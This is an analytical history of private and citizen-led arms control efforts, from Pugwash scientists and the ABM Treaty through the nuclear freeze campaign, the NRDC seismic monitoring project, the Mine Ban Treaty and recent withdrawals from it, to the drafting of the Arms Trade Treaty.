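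The Soviet leadership was slow to accept limits on missile defence. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the case against missile defences to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. But arms talks opened in 1969, and in 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty. Neither could defend its whole territory, but each could keep two small ABM sites, one round its capital and one at a missile field. A 1974 amendment cut this to one site each. In the preamble the governments agreed that limits on ABMs would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war, as the scientists had argued. They also chose to verify the treaty with satellites and other national means, which avoided the dispute over inspectors that had blocked a ban on underground tests. The treaty remained in force until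 the United States withdrew in 2002.

By then the scientists had moved some distance from Russell's manifesto. He and Einstein had wanted governments to give up war, while the ABM Treaty protected each side's ability to destroy the other. Some Japanese members of Pugwash had objected to this shift in the 1960s, because they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and thought the Americans and Soviets had settled for managing them.

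### What the archives and interviews show

The case that Pugwash influenced the Soviet government depends heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. For his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, he used Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides. He had access to papers of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. These papers contained less than he might have wished, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

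*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, by a researcher named Rani, checks his account of the ABM Treaty claim by claim and finds good evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical about limiting missile defences in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after credited those meetings with the change. Soviet scientists remembered the period similarly. In the 1980s a committee of the Soviet Academy wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, recalling that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. The federation's chairman described the letter in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*,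 published in Physics Today. The committee was then trying to enlist Americans against President Reagan's missile-defence plans, so it had a motive to flatter them, but its recollection fits the earlier evidence.

It is much harder to show that the scientists then changed the minds of Soviet leaders. Several of them had personal or institutional links to Leonid Brezhnev, who had succeeded Khrushchev, and to Kosygin. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Doty group in December 1967, and Evangelista believes that a KGB agent in the Pugwash delegation may have reported directly to the Soviet leadership. But Rani found very little evidence that any scientist made the case against ABMs to a leader. The secrecy of Soviet policymaking could explain the lack of evidence, but it also makes it hard to confirm that no scientist did so.

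The most direct document in Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) is a report that Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote for the Academy's leadership in September 1972. He listed six agreements that he thought had come from Pugwash proposals, including the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty. Millionshchikov was asking for continued government support, so he had good reason to make the list long. For the test ban, at least, he gave Pugwash more credit than the letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev justify.

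Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the ABM Treaty. By the end of the 1960s they had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States, which made a deal between equals possible. The arms race also strained their smaller economy more than the American one, and Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted an arms-control success. They could hear the case against missile defence from American officials, as Kosygin did at Glassboro, and a few Soviet citizens had reached the same view by reading American publications. Soviet strategy was also shifting from striking first towards deterring an attack, mostly because of changes in military thinking.

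The state of the technology is the most serious of these rival explanations. If Soviet engineers had already told their leaders that ABMs would not work, the leaders had little reason to keep them and would have signed regardless of what the scientists said. Evangelista believes that enough optimism about the weapons remained for the scientists' advice to matter. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely, but still describes the treaty as a big win for unofficial diplomacy. That seems generous if there is an even chance that it would have happened anyway, and one reader of her study made much the same objection. Kubbig goes further and says that the Americans brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position", which is a more confident claim than the surviving evidence justifies.

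Another political scientist, Emanuel Adler (1992), traces the idea in *The emergence of cooperation* to an American epistemic community that worked out a theory of arms control at home before it spread to the Soviet Union. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories rather than experience. Adler describes the community as several factions that shared some common ground and the same opponents.

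A good example of the community is an arms-control seminar that Harvard and MIT ran around 1960. Its participants included Doty, the economist Thomas Schelling, and Henry Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser when the ABM Treaty was signed. Jerome Wiesner and McGeorge Bundy also took part, and both went to work for Kennedy. On the American side, several people who had helped to develop the idea took jobs in government, so it did not have to reach the government from outside.

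Adler compares the process to evolution. Experts produce many ideas, politicians select a few, and those that survive spread to other countries. He contrasts this with structural realism, the theory that states act according to the balance of power among them, whatever experts think. Adler's account is strongest in explaining how governments decide which weapons to limit, since equal arsenals do not settle that choice. A realist would say that two equally armed rivals had an interest in limiting ABMs and would have reached a treaty without expert seminars. But in 1967 Kosygin thought it reasonable to limit missiles and keep building defences, and somebody had to make the opposite case to him. McNamara's part in the argument shows that an official could do this.

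Rani found no sign that the Pugwash conferences produced the argument against ABMs, which American scientists had already worked out at home. The conferences let Soviet and American scientists who trusted each other meet repeatedly, at a time when they had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. She doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race directly, since the Soviet stockpile of warheads grew quickly after 1972. She thinks its main benefit was to improve relations and make later agreements easier to negotiate.

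### Delegates who reported to their government

Critics in the United States believed the Soviet government was using Pugwash. In 1961 the staff of a Senate subcommittee on internal security published a critical analysis of the conferences, and the harshest opponents called Pugwash a Communist front. Soviet hardliners accused it of serving Western imperialism.

The American critics were largely right about the facts. The Soviet government decided which scientists could attend, watched them abroad and tried to control what they said, with mixed success. In the early years it hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. A Soviet scientist who departed too openly from the official line risked losing his place, and a Western colleague could not easily tell whether he was hearing a personal opinion or an instruction.

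The reply is that these ties made the Soviet delegates worth talking to, because nobody in the Kremlin would have read a truly independent physicist's report. Millionshchikov told the Academy in 1972 that Pugwash was important because its participants could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible for arms control. Evangelista thinks the closed Soviet system made scientists more influential in one respect, because leaders respected and listened to them, whereas American scientists had to compete with many other groups for a president's attention.

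The Americans also had links to their government. Evangelista and colleagues report that some kept in close touch with the White House because this gave them more credibility with foreign colleagues. In the early 1960s the State Department tried to control them, and forbade members of one official advisory board from pursuing talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. But an American scientist could sign a joint statement without asking permission, and his government could disown it.

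Khrushchev treated the scientists' agreement in London on the black boxes as a sign that the two countries were nearly agreed. This was a natural mistake, since his own delegates needed permission to attend. Kennedy told him that the Americans who signed had spoken only for themselves, had not consulted responsible officials, and included no seismologists. Khrushchev credited the idea to two British scientists, as Kennedy had in October, but in December Kennedy said that it had been reported to him as a Soviet proposal. Kennedy wanted more inspections than Khrushchev would allow, and a Soviet proposal was easier for him to resist than one from an ally.

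By the time missile defence became the main subject, the Soviet government had relaxed its control over the Soviet participants. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued in front of the foreign participants for limits on ABMs, and a military official from the same delegation argued against them. Soviet political leaders took notice of the disagreement.

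## The nuclear freeze, a proposal written for citizens to vote on

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, began in arms control as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. According to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign she later started, she learned there that the test-ban talks of 1963 had stalled because one side wanted seven inspections a year and the other wanted three, and she wondered, "Why not compromise on five?" In 1980 she published a proposal that she hoped ordinary voters would take up, whereas the Pugwash scientists had tried to persuade governments in private.

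### One demand

By 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg, by then a doctoral student at MIT, told them in December that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Their leaders asked her to write up the idea. She circulated a draft among activists for comment, and in April 1980 her new research institute and three religious peace groups published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

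Forsberg called the freeze proposal "a short statement" in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, a WGBH television history. It made one demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" and do the same for missiles and new aircraft designed primarily to deliver them. To argue for the freeze, Forsberg wrote that the two countries had some 50,000 nuclear weapons, enough to destroy every city in the northern hemisphere within half an hour, and planned to build 20,000 more. She also listed better uses for the money. She left cuts in existing arsenals, and other countries' weapons, for later.

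A negotiator would soon have found gaps in the Call. For instance, many warplanes can carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs, so somebody would have had to decide which ones were "designed primarily" for nuclear use. The Call was a statement of principles, and Forsberg deliberately kept it simple. She told Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". To judge an ordinary arms treaty, a voter has to know how many warheads each type of missile carries and whether one ceiling makes up for another, but anyone can understand a proposal that both sides stop. She had considered a second demand, for an end to military intervention abroad, but dropped it before she wrote the Call.

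A tribute to her published by Common Dreams (2008) insists that the freeze was not a marketing exercise for disarmament. Her remarks to Time show that she considered its appeal, but the two accounts are compatible. She was a specialist who thought a total halt was good policy, and she could also explain it to non-specialists. Current campaigns for an AI treaty are looking for the same combination. Several retired officials endorsed the Call, including William Colby, a former head of the CIA; Clark Clifford, a former defence secretary; and George Kennan, who had helped to design American policy towards the Soviet Union after 1945.

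### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, planned to win over peace groups, then large organizations such as churches and unions, then the general public, and only then to bring the freeze into elections. But supporters in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns on the same day that Ronald Reagan, who had promised a large military build-up, won the presidency. Time reported that the Call had attracted little attention until then.

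In March 1981 activists met in Washington to plan a national campaign. Some wanted to attack American militarism as a whole, but the conference kept to the single demand. The organizers put their headquarters in St. Louis, well away from the East Coast peace groups, and Forsberg said she wanted the movement to be "very middle class".

A year later 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. In Cornwall it came up between a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a car park. A retired army colonel thought it "pretty silly" for a town to advise the country on foreign policy. Northfield rejected the freeze by one vote. On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, supporters gathered in New York for what was then the largest political rally in American history. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million, and *Calling to Halt* puts it at about three-quarters of a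 million.

The freeze was on the ballot in ten states that autumn, in Wisconsin in September and in nine others on 2 November. It lost only in Arizona. Counting the cities and counties that also voted, about a third of the American electorate could vote on it. The votes were advisory. Californians, for example, voted on whether their governor should write to Washington, because the organizers had heard that state law allowed no ballot measure on national policy.

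The organizers changed the wording to suit the voters, so voters in different states endorsed somewhat different policies. In California the businessman Harold Willens, who put a good deal of money into the campaign, had them add a promise that the United States would verify Soviet compliance. He also removed a clause about spending the savings on social needs, which polls suggested might lose the measure nearly 10 per cent of the vote. It passed by less than five points, so his changes may have saved it. But New Jersey's question mentioned spending the savings on tax cuts and human services, and it passed easily. In Massachusetts, according to the City of Somerville's election archive, the question was about a moratorium "and reduction", negotiated with the Soviet Union "and other nations".

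The state counts in the table come from Ballotpedia's pages on *California Proposition 12*, *New Jersey Public Question No. 1* and Rhode Island's *Proposal 10*.

| Date | Who voted | For the freeze | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Three state senate districts in Massachusetts | 59% | 41% |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | 202 | 204 |
| November 1982 | California | 3,871,345 (52%) | 3,528,463 (48%) |
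| November 1982 | New Jersey | 1,250,468 (66%) | 643,780 (34%) |
| November 1982 | Rhode Island | 169,660 (59%) | 119,453 (41%) |
| May 1983 | House of Representatives | 278 | 149 |

In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, sponsored a softer version of the proposal in Congress. Forsberg had wanted the two governments to adopt a freeze, but under the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution they would "decide when and how to achieve" one, according to the National Academies' history of the debate. In August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a call for reductions to equal levels. The defeated text also endorsed SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range missiles, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, so some members may have opposed it for that reason.

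The House finally passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983. By then, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the freeze did not cover submarines and had to be consistent with keeping the two sides' nuclear capabilities equal. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that Reagan's supporters had also added a clause that would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution was not binding, so a member could vote for it and then vote to fund new missiles. Reagan called the final version "greatly improved" but still rejected it. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar resolution.

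### Soviet advantages and hidden factories

Reagan's main objection, that a freeze would "only codify existing Soviet advantages", was politically effective. In one poll, 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed when the question included the premise that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead.

In January 1983, the Princeton researchers Feiveson and von Hippel answered him in *The freeze and the counterforce race* with a count of long-range weapons. The United States had 9,378 warheads and the Soviet Union 8,029, but the Soviet Union led in land-based missiles accurate enough to destroy missiles in underground silos. It had, or soon would have, about four warheads on such missiles for every American silo, while the United States had one and a half for every Soviet silo.

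The Soviet lead in silo-destroying warheads threatened only part of the American arsenal, because the United States kept just a quarter of its warheads in silos. Even if a Soviet attack destroyed all of those, the United States could retaliate from submarines at sea, which the Soviet navy had no good way of threatening. The Soviet Union kept two-thirds of its warheads in silos, so it had more to fear from accurate missiles, and the Reagan administration planned to build thousands. Feiveson and von Hippel thought Soviet leaders might respond by preparing to launch at the first warning of an attack. With some of the new American missiles only ten minutes' flight away, a false alarm could start a war. On this view, the United States would be safer accepting the Soviet lead than trying to catch up.

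Freeze supporters had a weaker answer for Europe. The Soviet Union had already deployed new medium-range missiles that could reach Western Europe, and NATO planned to begin deploying its own in late 1983. An immediate freeze would have stopped NATO's deployment and left the Soviet missiles in place. The administration made this complaint early, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1982). NATO's governments had agreed to the new missiles because they worried about the balance in Europe, though supporters could say that only the overall balance counted.

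The other common objection was that nobody could verify a halt, but that depended on what was being halted. Satellites could spot new silos and submarines, and seismometers could detect most underground tests, but a factory making warheads might look like any other factory. A total halt is easier to verify than a ceiling in one way, because a single new missile proves cheating and inspectors don't have to count every missile.

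The production of plutonium and enriched uranium was the hardest part of the freeze to verify. A contributor to a Federation of American Scientists newsletter thought inspectors could verify a halt with established methods, helped by satellites, if both governments let them into some nuclear plants. But he pointed out that each country might already hold many tens of tons of this material and could keep making warheads from it while inspectors correctly reported that its plants were idle. Supporters of the freeze had no complete answer. Their best reply was that a government would gain little from cheating on that scale unless it also tested or deployed something new.

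### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists could act on one part of the freeze, the halt to nuclear testing. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped Soviet tests in July 1985 and said that verification would not be an obstacle to a ban. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that American and Soviet scientists jointly run three seismic stations near each country's main test site. The Academy's vice-president, Evgeny Velikhov, obtained his government's approval within a week. The plan resembled the 1962 idea of sealed stations, except that foreign scientists would help staff the new ones.

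NRDC had a month to begin, and raised about $1 million in three weeks from foundations, individuals and the public. It expected the first year to cost $2.4 million, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The first station started work on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the Kazakh test site. According to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), the teams began with portable seismometers on the surface, mostly on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and later lowered more sensitive ones into granite boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise.

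The stations recorded earthquakes, industrial blasts, American tests in Nevada and the background noise that hides small explosions, but they did not record Soviet tests. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every explosion and sealed the instruments. The teams then had trouble getting back to restart them, and the stations were off about half the time over roughly the next two months.

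Cochran replied that the purpose was to show that nobody could test in secret, and that the Soviet government was now giving notice of its tests by turning the stations off. This is a fair point, since a country could hardly hide a test by first sealing the seismometers. But a government that can switch off the instruments when it likes has accepted much less than a treaty would require.

The results were still useful. Three seismologists had calculated that 25 such stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 outside it could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, even if the tester set them off in a large cavern to muffle them. The calculation assumed that sites in the Soviet Union were quiet enough and that high-frequency waves travelled well through the rock there. The first data were consistent with both assumptions.

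The stations also helped with a dispute about an existing treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, partly because Soviet explosions produced strong seismic waves. But the rock deep under Kazakhstan weakens these waves less than the rock under Nevada does, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger than one of the same size in Nevada. The American government knew the size of its own tests, so recordings of them in Kazakhstan showed how much the waves weakened on the way. Waves travelling in the other direction weaken by the same amount, so analysts could use the recordings to correct their estimates of Soviet tests. The early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

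Both governments tried to use the project to their advantage. The Soviet leadership ordered newspaper and television coverage when it approved the stations. The Reagan administration gave NRDC an export licence in just over a week, but Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly criticized the project. Soviet seismologists could get visas to visit the Nevada sites only if they watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of a device for measuring large explosions at close range. The administration wanted the Soviet government to accept that device as a condition of ratifying the 150-kiloton treaty. The Soviet authorities would not let the seismologists attend, so the visitors got only seven days in the United States. While in California, they helped choose the Nevada sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

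The project had its clearest effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first time it had adopted a binding moratorium. NRDC says the measure passed because its project persuaded moderate members that the Soviet attitude to verification was changing. NRDC had an interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with its claim. House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

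Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a test ban in the 1980s presented ordinary uncertainties in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw. If so, better seismometers could not have won those opponents over, though they could persuade members of Congress who were honestly unsure. NRDC's stations did not address the problem of verifying production.

### What changed in Reagan's policy

David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, ran a group from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, and told its members to speak against the freeze around the country. Reagan said "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated it.

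Reagan's statements about nuclear war also changed quickly. On 31 March 1982, three weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, he invited the Soviet Union to join in substantial reductions. In April he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, according to Wittner, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner concludes that by the early 1990s the campaign had achieved its objectives.

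Wittner gives the freeze too much credit, because the two governments never agreed to one. Reagan won re-election in 1984 against a party that had promised a freeze, and he went on building new missiles. He had promised talks in May 1981, when the freeze had won votes only in some New England towns. According to the History News Network, he did so largely because the West German government and other allies wanted talks. The timing of the treaties also weakens Wittner's case. The movement was strongest in 1982 and 1983, when the superpowers agreed on very little. They agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles in 1987, after the American movement had shrunk and Gorbachev had come to power. Gorbachev credited Western peace groups with influencing him, but he also had a failing economy to consider.

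The movement probably made Reagan speak more carefully and offer reductions sooner, but it is much harder to credit the movement with the treaties. His offers may have weakened the movement, since voters who heard the president promise to cut nuclear weapons had less reason to campaign for a freeze. Part of the Call became law in 1992, the year after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Congress suspended American nuclear tests through an amendment that Hatfield co-sponsored.

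In 1987 Forsberg judged that the freeze had "worked as a movement" but had not ended the arms race. She told WGBH that politicians had deflected it with "lip service", and that the next movement would have to insist on legislation. She took comfort in the growth of local peace groups, from a few hundred in the late 1970s to 5,000 in 1986, according to her institute. Her wording survives in the Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025), whose signatories ask the leaders of all nuclear-armed states for "a mutual and verifiable halt".

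## Landmines, the arms trade and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

Forsberg's nuclear freeze proposal won most of the ballot votes held on it but never became a treaty. Three later campaigns produced treaties. Their organizers focused less on the great powers and more on middle powers whose diplomats could sponsor a treaty text.

### Landmines and the way round the consensus rule

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or trips its wire, and can still do so decades after the soldiers have left. In 1992 six organizations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The veterans' foundation employed the campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams. The campaign wanted governments to stop using, making, stockpiling and selling these mines, without exceptions, a demand about as simple as the freeze.

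The obvious place to ask for a ban was the review of a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, which already had some weak rules on mines. But the review worked under a consensus rule, so any one state could block a decision, and Russia, China and India had large stocks of mines that they meant to keep. In May 1996 the review produced a requirement that metal detectors must be able to find the mines, and that mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves. Governments had up to nine years to comply. Campaigners thought this might be worse than nothing, since it gave armies a reason to order new mines. (Talks on autonomous weapons later ran into the same rule in the same forum.)

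While the review was under way, campaigners had been meeting the few governments that favoured a ban. These governments grew into a core group that included Canada, Austria, Norway, Belgium, Mexico and South Africa. In October 1996 Canada held a conference in Ottawa for supporters of a ban, and let each government decide whether it counted as a supporter. At the end Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited them all to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. He had warned very few governments beforehand, and some diplomats were angry.

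Axworthy's invitation got round the consensus rule by letting the group meet on its own, so governments that opposed a ban could no longer stop the others from negotiating one. The supporters met in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, and in September 1997 they negotiated the final text in Oslo, where a two-thirds vote could settle a dispute.

Diplomats at Austria's foreign ministry wrote the draft that became the Mine Ban Treaty. They circulated a first version in late 1996 and revised it before the Oslo negotiations. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had called for a ban and supplied much of the pressure for it, and it had its own draft treaty. The campaign and the Red Cross also commented in detail on the Austrian text, and the campaign contributed a good deal of editing. At Oslo, campaigners could attend and speak but not vote.

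The 1996 rules covered mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near, so a manufacturer could claim that its product was primarily for something else. In an important edit, the Oslo text dropped the word "primarily", as campaigners wanted. Forsberg's Call had the same gap, but the freeze never reached the stage where negotiators had to close it.

The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, an exemption for mines that protect anti-tank mines, and an easier way to withdraw in wartime. The conference refused, and the United States did not sign. If the conference had required consensus, the United States could have insisted on its exceptions or blocked the treaty. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. It entered into force in 1999.

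Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The ban also seems to have affected some countries that have not joined it. The United States did not use anti-personnel mines for about three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002, although no treaty barred it from doing so.

### The countries that left

No member left the Ottawa Convention for 26 years after it entered into force. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals at the end of 2025 and Finland did so in January 2026, as UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all cited the Russian threat. They had also joined late, with Poland ratifying and Finland acceding only in 2012.

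Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, deputy head of the Polish parliament's defence committee, told reporters that Ukraine had slowed the Russian invasion with almost three million anti-personnel mines. The claim is surprising because Ukraine was a member of the treaty and had promised never to use such mines. Her stronger argument was that if war came, there would be mines on Polish soil anyway, and the only question was whether some of them would be Polish. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours, according to Mail.ru's *СМИ* (2026), which cited Reuters.

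Ukraine could not leave the treaty as its neighbours did. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters had foreseen that a government under attack would be most tempted to leave. Ukraine has instead announced that it is "suspending" the treaty for the duration of the war. Global Rift notes that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

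About 162 countries remain members, according to *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by Boursorama. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon joined in 2026 while it was in a conflict. But Poland and Finland are preparing to put mines back in their arsenals, and Ukraine is making new ones, including 3D-printed mines that drones can drop. The campaign's research arm, Landmine Monitor, found that Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and possibly the United States used mines in the period it studied.

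Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use and production to the casualties of 2025, when mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020. That total includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and Myanmar, the country with the most casualties, never joined the treaty. The rise is therefore poor evidence that withdrawals from the treaty have already hurt anyone. In the mid-1990s, the usual rough estimate was about 2,000 casualties a month.

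The withdrawals weaken the claim, often made by campaigners, that because of the treaty no decent government would consider using these mines, since five European democracies reconsidered them as soon as they feared invasion.

### How one rule on arms exports changed

After Ottawa, activists turned to the ordinary rifles, shells and vehicles that kill people in most wars. Puley argued in *Codes of Conduct and the Legal Trade in Light Weapons* for an agreement among many countries to keep such weapons from buyers who would use them for aggression or human rights abuses. Few people wanted to ban the arms trade outright, because governments also buy weapons for lawful defence. The drafters therefore had to write a test to separate acceptable sales from unacceptable ones, which is much harder than writing a prohibition.

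Ireland's ambassador to the UN had already proposed a global code on 23 October 1992, according to a parliamentary question recorded in Dáil Éireann's *Conventional Arms Transfers* (1992). The private effort began three years later with Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. He and fellow laureates presented an International Code of Conduct on Arms Transfers in New York on 29 May 1997. Fifteen laureates signed it, including the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body, according to the committee's *AFSC Joins Nobel Peace Laureate Effort* (1997). Archbishop Desmond Tutu was also a member of the group, according to EarthAction's *End the Arms Bazaar* (1998).

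Amnesty International was both a laureate and one of the code's drafters, as Susan Waltz, who chaired its executive committee, said in her speech at the launch. She added that Amnesty was asking members in over 100 countries to take the code to their governments (Waltz (1997), in *International Code of Conduct on Arms Transfers*). Besides the laureates' fame, the code had the lawyers and local branches of the organizations behind them.

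The code judged the buying country, which could import arms only if it met a list of conditions, including protecting human rights, promoting democracy and publishing its military spending. Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* (2014), a history and legal analysis of the later treaty, explains that governments found this too ambitious because failing any one condition meant a total embargo. For example, an exporter would have to refuse to sell a coastguard radar to a government whose police torture prisoners, even though the radar would not be used for torture.

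In 2001 a group of NGOs circulated a rewritten version, the draft Framework Convention on International Arms Transfers. A resolution that year by Graduate Women International, a federation of women's associations, still described it as based on the laureates' code. But the drafters now based the rules on what the weapons would be used for, and took their standards from obligations that states already had. The drafts required an exporter to refuse if it knew, or ought to have known, that the arms were likely to be used in serious violations. This was legally cautious and also politically clever, because a diplomat would find it more awkward to object to a summary of treaties his own country had ratified than to dismiss the laureates' own proposals.

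The same network then turned the draft convention back into principles. The steering committee behind them dated from 2000. Its members included Oxfam, Saferworld, the Arias Foundation and Brazil's Viva Rio, according to Control Arms, the campaign that Amnesty, Oxfam and a small-arms network launched in 2003. Amnesty International's *Compilation of Global Principles for Arms Transfers* (2006) has the full text, with legal advice from the Lauterpacht Centre at Cambridge University. Small Arms Survey dates the principles to 2009, three years after Amnesty published them. The six principles take up two or three pages, and long notes after them tie each phrase to a treaty, a UN guideline or a regional agreement.

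Most private drafters start with principles and hope that somebody will write the treaty. These drafters already had a treaty text but chose to campaign on a shorter set of principles. A government can support a principle without defending every detail of an NGO's draft, and its diplomats can then take satisfaction in writing the treaty themselves.

According to their introduction, the principles "bring together States' existing obligations", but some reflect only "widely accepted emerging norms", which means they were not yet law. One note records that eastern African governments had used the exact wording of the second principle, on existing legal limits, in their 2005 guidelines on small arms. This is good evidence that the text was spreading. The notes do not show who copied whom, though the NGO drafts had been in circulation since 2001.

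### The mandate and the treaty

The campaign had wide NGO support by then, but it won little support from governments until Costa Rica and Britain took it up. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, endorsed a treaty in September 2004. In June 2006 campaigners handed the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, a petition with a million faces. In October seven governments, including Costa Rica and Britain, submitted a resolution they had drafted together.

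The General Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 61/89, by 153 votes to one (the United States), with 24 abstentions. The Assembly asked for governments' views on the "feasibility, scope and draft parameters" of a binding treaty, and for a group of governmental experts to study the question. The resolution did not commit anyone to a rule on abuses, but it established the treaty's subject and the aim of making it "legally binding".

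The full mandate took three more years. In 2009 the Obama administration reversed the American position on condition that the negotiating conference work by consensus. Supporters accepted this condition because the United States accounted for almost 40 per cent of the world arms market that year, according to a footnote in Bellal's *Implications of International Law for a Future Arms Trade Treaty*. They hoped to avoid losing the United States, as the landmine campaigners had when they left the consensus forum.

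They nearly lost the treaty as a result. A conference in July 2012 ended without agreement after the United States and then Russia asked for more time. A second failed in March 2013 when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. The supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The exporters had bargained over the wording for years on the understanding that each of them had a veto, so the treaty still contains the concessions they won.

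The rule against arming people who commit atrocities shows these concessions most clearly.

| Text | Main authors | When an exporter must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Laureates' code, 1997 | Nobel laureates, with Amnesty International | The buyer fails to protect human rights, whatever it is buying |
| Framework convention, from 2001 | NGOs and lawyers | The exporter knows, or ought to know, that serious violations are likely |
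| Global Principles, 2006 | The same NGO network | The arms "will be used or are likely to be used" for gross violations of human rights law or serious violations of the laws of war |
| UN resolution 61/89, 2006 | Seven governments | No rule yet |
| Draft treaty, July 2012 | The conference president | The transfer is "for the purpose of" helping to commit atrocities |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013, Article 6 | Governments | The exporter "has knowledge" that the arms "would be used" for genocide, crimes against humanity or listed war crimes |
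| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013, Article 7 | Governments | There is an "overriding risk" of a serious violation of human rights law or the laws of war |

The 2012 wording was weak because hardly any exporter sells arms for the purpose of causing a massacre. Lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that this test of intent made the ban "inoperable". Negotiators improved the 2013 text by changing "purpose" to "knowledge", but they did not restore the word "likely", which the NGOs had used since 2001.

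The campaigners may have made this a little easier for governments. On the eve of the 2006 vote, Irene Khan, who led Amnesty, summed up the treaty by saying that nobody should transfer weapons "if they will be used for serious violations of human rights", according to Amnesty International UK. Her summary left out the more demanding half of the principle Amnesty had published that year. "Will be used" is close to what Article 6 now requires, and an exporter can very rarely be sure of that beforehand.

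Article 7 covers the uncertain cases, but its term "overriding" has no agreed meaning. Most of the states that spoke on the point wanted "substantial" instead. The United States wanted "overriding" because it thought a sale could do enough good for peace and security to outweigh a risk of abuse. According to Small Arms Survey, the translations also differ, with "high risk" in the official Arabic text and "absolute risk" in the Russian.

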